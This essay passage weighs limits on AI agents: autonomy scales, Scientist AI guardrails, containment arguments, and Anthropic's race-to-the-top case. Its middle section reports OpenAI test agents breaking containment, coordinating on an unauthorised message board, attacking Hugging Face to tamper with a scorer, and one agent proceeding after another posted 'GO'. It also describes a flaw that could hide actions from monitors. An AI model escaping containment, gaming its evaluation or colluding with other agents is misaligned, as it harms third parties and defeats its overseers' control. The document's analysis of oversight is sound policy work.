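However, taking a risk is usually less blameworthy than intending the harm. Suppose that 1,000 commanders each use a weapon with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking people who are surrendering, and one of the weapons does so. The unlucky commander took the same risk as the other 999. If human soldiers would have made that mistake more often, using the weapon may even have been the right decision, and there could then be a massacre for which nobody deserves blame. Sparrow would find this unacceptable, but people accept that nobody may be to blame when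 the brakes fail on a properly maintained bus. His argument depends on whether killing in war is different from a road accident in requiring someone to blame.

Even without settling that, there is a good case for banning weapons whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate. Deploying such a weapon would then be an offence, and investigators could usually find out who ordered it. The responsibility gap is a much weaker reason to ban a weapon that behaves predictably within a small area for a short time.

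The gap also matters less for the most extreme dangers. Nobody would be left to assign blame after human extinction, so the case for restricting AI agents that might cause it has to rest on the duty to prevent it.

### Mitchell and colleagues on AI agents

The best-known proposal to limit civilian agents came from four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They distinguish five levels:

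| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces an output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Chooses between paths through the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to give it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step to take next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
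| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing, on this scale |

The same error can do more damage at each higher level. A simple processor's false answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a tool-calling system may use the wrong tool because of the error, and a multi-step agent may base a long series of actions on it. Security changes most at the last level, where an agent writes its own code and may create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders.

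Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values and find that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. For assistance, efficiency and relevance, both benefits and risks grow with autonomy. An agent might guide a blind person on a busy staircase, or a robot might defuse a bomb. But an agent with access to a bank account so that it can shop for its user could also empty the account.

They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. Their analysis makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but does not show that going from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous agents would do more harm than good. They write that each further level of autonomy offers more ways to assist people, and that greater autonomy may help agents find environmental solutions that humans would not foresee. They also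 relied on research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could kill millions, but a much weaker one for supervising an agent that organizes a user's files.

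It is also unclear which systems they would ban. Their scale puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would include many ordinary programming assistants. Their text describes a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". A programming assistant confined to a sealed test computer would therefore be fully autonomous according to the scale but not the text. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. A programming assistant that only pursues its user's goals would not meet that definition, wherever it runs.

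### Scientist AI and Aguirre's three properties

Other researchers have asked how people could get the benefits of very intelligent AI without giving it autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each, and the other would use those theories to answer questions.

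Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could also check the actions of less trustworthy agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

which is the probability of harm under each theory, weighted by how likely that theory is to be true. If the total exceeded a threshold that people had set, the system would block the action.

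Suppose an agent wants to run a command on a hospital's computers. Under a theory with a 90% probability of being correct, the chance of harm is 0.1%, but under a rival theory with a 10% probability, it is 40%. The weighted estimate is about 4%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the command. A system that used only the more likely theory would allow it. The method is cautious when theories disagree, but it fails if none of the theories it includes predicts the danger. No computer could evaluate every possible theory, so a real system would have to approximate the estimate.

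Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would allow systems that don't combine all three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but does one job, and a chat model may be general and intelligent but have little autonomy. Systems strong in two of the properties would face stricter rules than those strong in one.

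He also wants to cap the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, and the computing used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second. The training cap is 100 times the threshold for advanced AI in the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers whose systems stayed below the caps but combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

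Both proposals would preserve many of the benefits that Bostrom counts as lost to delay. A Scientist AI could suggest a treatment for a disease, and specialised systems could help design the drug. Progress would probably be slower than with autonomous agents, since people would have to plan and supervise the experiments. Whether the slower pace is acceptable depends partly on how long these tools would take to find the treatments that agents might find.

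### Turning a tool into an agent

Adding autonomy to a finished model is much easier than adding intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a short loop that keeps running the next step until the model's output ends the loop. Anyone with access to a capable chat model can write such a loop and connect it to email or a bank account.

A model running in a loop needs to be reliable to be a competent agent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, but more reliable tools are still easier to turn into effective agents. There is also a commercial reason to turn tools into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that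 agents would outcompete tools because they save human labour and can learn to choose which information to gather.

Someone could even turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and having a program carry out each answer. The system would still have no hidden goal of its own, which is an advantage over an agent that deceives its users. But the most effective plan might involve taking over other computers or preventing anyone from shutting the program down, so a user with an ordinary goal could cause a disaster by letting the program carry it out.

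A law could deal with this by following the draft definition from the weapons talks, which covers a weapon together with the components that work with it. Under that definition, a drone becomes autonomous if a software update removes the operator from its targeting decisions. Regulators could likewise judge an AI model together with its loop, tools and permissions. If they applied the chair's test of capability to the model alone, they would have to count nearly every good chat model as an autonomous agent.

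Enforcement would still be difficult. A company can detect long automated sessions on its own servers, but nobody can reliably monitor a model that users have downloaded. Aguirre's proposal would also cap computing, which would help by limiting how capable a model could be before anyone ran it as an autonomous agent.

### The cost of approving every step

The simplest way to keep people in control would be to require their approval for each action. If an agent took 500 actions to complete a task and a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checking would take more than four hours. For many tasks it would be quicker to do the work without the agent. People also couldn't use agents for work that requires faster responses than a person can give, such as defending computers against an automated attack.

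Approval can also become a formality. People who have seen a system make hundreds of correct recommendations tend to accept the next one without checking, a problem called automation bias. Ada's society, in which machines make nearly all important decisions, could develop even if a human approved every decision.

It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as attacking a person, transferring a large sum or changing the agent's own permissions. For everything else, people could set limits in advance and let the agent work within them. The draft weapons rules take this approach by limiting area, duration and number of attacks. Shortly before the expert group adopted its final report, Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, told the group that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's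 use. A supporter of regulation could accept that if the limits were tight enough. But such limits protect people only if the system cannot get around them, and in 2026 several AI agents broke out of their test environments.

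## Containment and blame in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face, in the most serious escape OpenAI has reported. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, so containment failed. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything outside the test.

### How the attack unfolded

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert on 27 June. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's enquiry on 17 July.

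| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the message board and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security investigation and closes some of the gaps |
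| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests. Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and a day later it connects them to the attack |
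| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models carried out the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish another |

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, or "flag". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

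METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini puts the number of messages at 70,000. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market.

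METR and Redwood analysed the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, and found that the most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer functioned, in order to trick it or tamper with it. The agents were not mainly looking for the answers. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did nothing to raise the agents' scores.

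Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

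### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them one by one as it improved security. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

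OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set out new monitoring rules. Automated systems must now watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

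On 20 September another research model reached the internet during training, and OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the second pause in three months. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to that escape, although KQED's headline connects it with the government sites.

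OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed.

Both pauses were short and voluntary, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. METR and Redwood have since reported further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI released new models on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para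 serem lançadas* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models harder to control.

### Was OpenAI to blame?

People at OpenAI chose to run the test, chose its safeguards and could have stopped it, so the attack is not a good example of a responsibility gap. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have known and what they did about it.

OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would escape. In late May, its staff had seen agents on the internet without permission, and the June alert and July outage were two more warnings. In a July post, OpenAI also described a model that, unlike earlier ones, often kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment when it met an obstacle. The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company is weaker. OpenAI points out that the leaders who handled the July outage did not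 know about the message board. That may excuse them personally, but the company had the information and failed to pass it on. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight, and it would help to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

The evidence on reasonable care is worse for OpenAI. It had removed safeguards that it uses in its public products so it could measure the most its models could do. When it later tested agents with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Measuring a model's full ability may require removing its refusals, but OpenAI could still have monitored the models during the test. It had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but did not run them.

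OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it had improved its monitoring with the attack in mind, so the monitors it had in July might have performed worse. METR and Redwood cannot settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

An OpenAI spokesman responded to California's lawsuit over the attack by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, for example, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though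 many other tugs also lacked them.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents because it owned the computers they ran on. On 27 June its staff considered stopping the test and decided against it. During the attack they did not know there was anything to stop, and Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion into its systems. The September escape may be harder to excuse. TechSpot reported in its headline that the kill switch failed, and California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. No court has tested that claim. If it is true, OpenAI failed to stop a dangerous run promptly even after the July attack had shown why it needed to.

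OpenAI took a week to discover the July attack, which was a failure of monitoring rather than honesty. It disclosed its role one day after the discovery. But its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) gave a misleading account of the motive by saying that the agents were after the test solutions. The company corrected the account in August, but Forlini notes that it still had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

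The Medicare case is more troubling. OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the company was late in notifying the government. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot secure its systems or warn anyone affected. OpenAI's staff failed in their duty to disclose if they knew and waited, but if they hadn't noticed the intrusion, the monitoring was again at fault.

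OpenAI has made a serious effort at repair. It helped Hugging Face investigate, delayed valuable research and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its published accounts do not mention compensation. The September escape shows that its first repairs were inadequate. But if OpenAI really did detect that escape within minutes, its monitoring had improved a lot since July.

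The evidence supports accusing OpenAI of carelessness, but not of intending the attack. Dividing the blame within the company is much harder. The on-call staff who let the test continue may have had neither full information nor clear rules about when to stop. If so, more of the blame belongs to the managers who should have provided both.

### Can containment replace prohibition?

If developers could reliably contain powerful AI, there would be little reason to forbid them to build it. Critics of containment can say that in the July attack OpenAI, a leading company, failed to contain models far short of superintelligence. Defenders can answer that the company had left its best safeguards switched off.

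The defenders are probably right about models like those in the July attack, because the damage was limited and repairable. But even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough if one failure would be irreversible. Suppose each test run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to an attack on outside systems, and better safeguards cut this to 1 in 100,000. A company that does a million runs should still expect about ten attacks.

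Some computer scientists have argued that no containment method can offer a guarantee. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues based their argument on a famous result by Alan Turing. It can be put as follows:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, T. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, opens the gates of a dam and floods a town.
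3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether T ever finishes.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can work this out for every program.
5. So the checker cannot exist.

A containment procedure that stopped every harmful program and allowed every harmless one would need this checker. The argument applies to superintelligence because it could, in principle, run any program, including ones like the program in step 2.

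The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Turing's result means only that no single method can correctly check every program. The proof does not depend on intelligence, so the same limit applies to the programs on a phone. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for the safety software of a driverless metro line in Paris.

A checker can also avoid Turing's result by approving only the programs it can prove safe and blocking all the others, including many harmless ones. A regulator could likewise license only designs whose safety the developer can demonstrate. At first this rule might allow very little, because nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave.

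Another approach is to limit what the system can affect. Step 2 depends on the program being able to open a dam. A system that only answers mathematical questions, and whose proofs a separate program checks, has far fewer ways to cause harm. But this protection can fail if the designers' description of the system is wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested and validated, through flaws that the tests had missed. People may also act on a harmful answer, so even a well-isolated system has some influence on the world.

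### A Climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne have raised a stranger objection, which is that successful safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. Imagine a climber who is certain to fall at some point. Better gloves let her climb higher before she does, so a fall that would have broken her ankle kills her instead. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), they argue that some AI safety measures may work like the gloves. Their argument relies on three assumptions:

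- AI systems will fail sooner or later, whatever people do.
- The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it is likely to do.
- Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

Suppose a failure today would kill 1,000 people, and the harm AI could do doubles every year. Safety measures that postpone the failure by ten years would raise the death toll to about a million.

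The July attack makes the argument more plausible. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and improved its safeguards in response. If containment had worked, the company might have learned the same lesson later, from a more capable model. One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning might be the last.

The assumption that failure is inevitable is doubtful. If the risk stayed at 10% each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without failure would be only about 0.5%. But if the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of never failing would be about 81%. Bostrom's model likewise assumes that safety research can keep reducing the risk. Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimistic replies of this kind face serious difficulties. But these difficulties do not show that failure is certain, and the argument is much weaker without that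 premise.

The second assumption overlooks safety measures that make a failure less harmful. Monitoring, for example, can end an attack within minutes instead of days, so a powerful monitored system could do less damage than a weaker unmonitored one.

The argument also depends on an early failure stopping the climb. A climber with a broken ankle goes home, but AI developers may fix the immediate problem and carry on, as OpenAI did after July. If they do, allowing a small disaster would not prevent a larger one, and people would suffer both. Developers can also learn some of the same lessons from failures in controlled tests, without harming anyone.

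The third assumption is the most plausible. A company that trusts its safeguards has a reason to train a stronger model, and competitors may push it to do so. But a legal limit on models' capabilities would not have this effect, because it would work like a rule that the climber must stop at three metres. So if Cappelen and colleagues are right about measures that make further progress possible, their argument is a reason to be wary of containment when each success leads developers to build something more powerful, but not a reason to oppose restriction or prohibition.

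## Anthropic's case for building a technology it calls dangerous

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have since presented their company as the more careful developer. It builds some of the most capable AI models while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. If a drug company said this about its own product, people would expect it to stop. Anthropic argues that stopping would leave the world in more danger.

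### The race to the top

Amodei gave a full version of the argument in November. It can be laid out like this:

1. Many companies and states can build powerful AI, so somebody will build it whether or not Anthropic does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company makes its own models safer and can lead its rivals to adopt higher standards.
4. It influences its rivals most if it is at the frontier.
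5. This does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the competition.
6. So a careful company should build frontier AI.

Amodei does not list the fifth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but says Anthropic's record shows the strategy has worked overall.

He calls the process in the third premise a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

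Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. For example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. But in a response to the November essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither company has fully kept this promise, partly because each wants to protect its trade secrets. He also thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence.

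The fourth premise is Anthropic's reason for staying at the front. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better, and a footnote to his November essay says the race to the top still partly works for a company that is not leading. If so, Anthropic could stay a few months behind the leader, keep some of its influence and put less pressure on the others.

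### Promises about when to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its first formal promise to stop. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company would pause training if tests showed that a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. It allowed itself an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

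The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later listed this change among the company's failings. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The change fits the argument above. If a careful company does good mainly by staying near the front, it loses much of its influence by pausing while its rivals carry on. But almost any precaution that takes significant time or money reduces the company's lead, so it could use the same reasoning to skip nearly all of them. And if every leading developer will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause, because they are so close together. A rule that holds regardless of what rivals do would have to come from a government.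 Amodei seems to accept this, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down for two reasons. First, he said progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was now helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

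An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set joint standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

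Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. The models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to a 2023 pause is fair as far as laboratory research goes, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. In late 2026 the United States still had no federal law of the kind he wants.

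### The November proposals

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
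3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could extend this period substantially.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

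The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps build the next, so that AI systems don't produce generation after generation that nobody understands. Companies could still use AI in research, as they have for years to write code and filter data.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day waiting period, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei says that no incident prompted the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, and that the company will extend it beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety progress (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time (the Russian magazine Profil, *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть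 недель*). Parekh says that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security, joining dozens who had already moved, and that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse any of them.

They may buy very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would push back future milestones:

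| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. But even if they were off by a factor of two, the legal speed limit alone would gain less than the year or two Amodei wanted in September.

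The fifth principle could gain more, because an agency could hold a model back until its safeguards were adequate. Two of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval, Common Dreams reports. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than danger.

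### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

The first is a reason against a pause by one country or company. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The plan risks some of the American lead, though not necessarily all of it.

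AI's potential benefits are a serious reason to build it. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a year's delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points to save lives on balance. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk to 9%, should support the pause.

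Amodei has said least about the third reason. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without arguing for it. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Amodei and Hubinger could both be right, since a problem may be solvable before anyone knows how to solve it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. This promise depends on the beliefs of people who would lose a great deal of money by changing their minds, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to test results.

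### If I don't, someone else will

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks the work is wrong but takes the job because somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover cared about consequences, so he could not simply dismiss this excuse, but he thought people accept it too readily.

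One of Glover's examples involves 100 hungry villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. In the first raid, each of 100 bandits steals one villager's bowl. In the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager this time, but the villagers still lose all their food. Glover concluded that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. He also stressed side effects, since one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse.

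Anthropic claims more than the scientist does, because it says its participation makes things better. Its position is closer to a case that the British philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought utilitarians were too quick to say that George should obviously accept, because they gave no weight to the convictions he lived by. This objection applies more to Anthropic's employees than to the company, whose case depends mainly on the effects of its participation.

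An invented example shows how those effects could raise or lower the overall risk. Suppose a firm has a 25% chance of leading the field, and the risk of catastrophe will be two percentage points lower if it leads. On average, the firm then lowers the risk by 0.5 points. But if its entry speeds up the race enough to add one point, the risk rises by 0.5 points overall. To break even, the firm would need a 50% chance of leading or a four-point reduction when it leads. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

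| Situation | Points saved | Points added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm enters the race | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| It enters, and rivals adopt safer practices worth 0.8 points | 1.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| It has already entered, and leaving would not slow the race | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| It has already entered, and staying adds 0.5 points of new pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third row shows that even if a firm was wrong to enter the race, it could be right to stay in it. Anthropic therefore faces a different decision now from the one its founders made in 2021.

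Nobody knows the real numbers, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in favourable estimates. Its premises are also in some tension, because it would be surprising if Anthropic had a large influence on how carefully others build AI and almost none on how fast. If the company were easy to replace, rivals would advance just as fast without it, so the points it adds would be close to zero. But rivals that pay enough attention to copy its safety practices probably also respond when it releases a stronger model.

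### Complicity

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part, even if their own contribution made no difference. On this view, someone who joins a reckless race shares responsibility for it.

Taking part may still be justified. In 1994 the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, withdrew from Rwandan refugee camps because the perpetrators of the genocide controlled them and were diverting aid. Other sections stayed for a time because the refugees needed doctors. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to other people's wrongdoing can be the right choice overall, even though there is still a moral reason against it. Anthropic's defenders could say the same about joining an AI race they would prefer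 did not exist.

Unlike the aid workers, who had not created the danger in the camps, Anthropic builds frontier models itself. If one of its models caused a catastrophe, the company would be more than an accomplice, and the possibility that a rival's model would have done the same a few months later would be a poor defence.

Häggström (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their rivals do. He assumes that AI would be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of models, so waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days. Since Amodei thinks waits of 60 to 90 days would be better, Häggström sees no excuse for Anthropic not to wait that long already.

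Amodei could reply that stopping would delay only Anthropic's own models, and might make a catastrophe more likely if less careful companies took its place. That is a reasonable argument against leaving the field, but a weaker one against a longer waiting period. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days each time would set the company back a few months, so it would probably stay close enough to the front to keep much of its influence.

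### Self-interest and the share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and Amodei published his proposals 11 days later. The conservative site Hot Air claims the proposals are meant to hold back competitors and put Anthropic's associates in charge of auditing the industry, but it gives no sources for its more personal insinuations. It also complains that sample legislation Anthropic circulated set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of the computing used for today's largest models. A threshold that low might burden smaller developers. Amodei answers that the rules his company supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, and its June framework exempted developers with low AI revenue and research spending.

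Others made similar charges before the listing. When Anthropic raised the idea of a temporary slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company did not intend to slow down and called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the company wanted the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

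Some of Anthropic's precautions have been expensive. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He also mentioned filters on biological questions, which frustrate legitimate scientists, and the company's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were very costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

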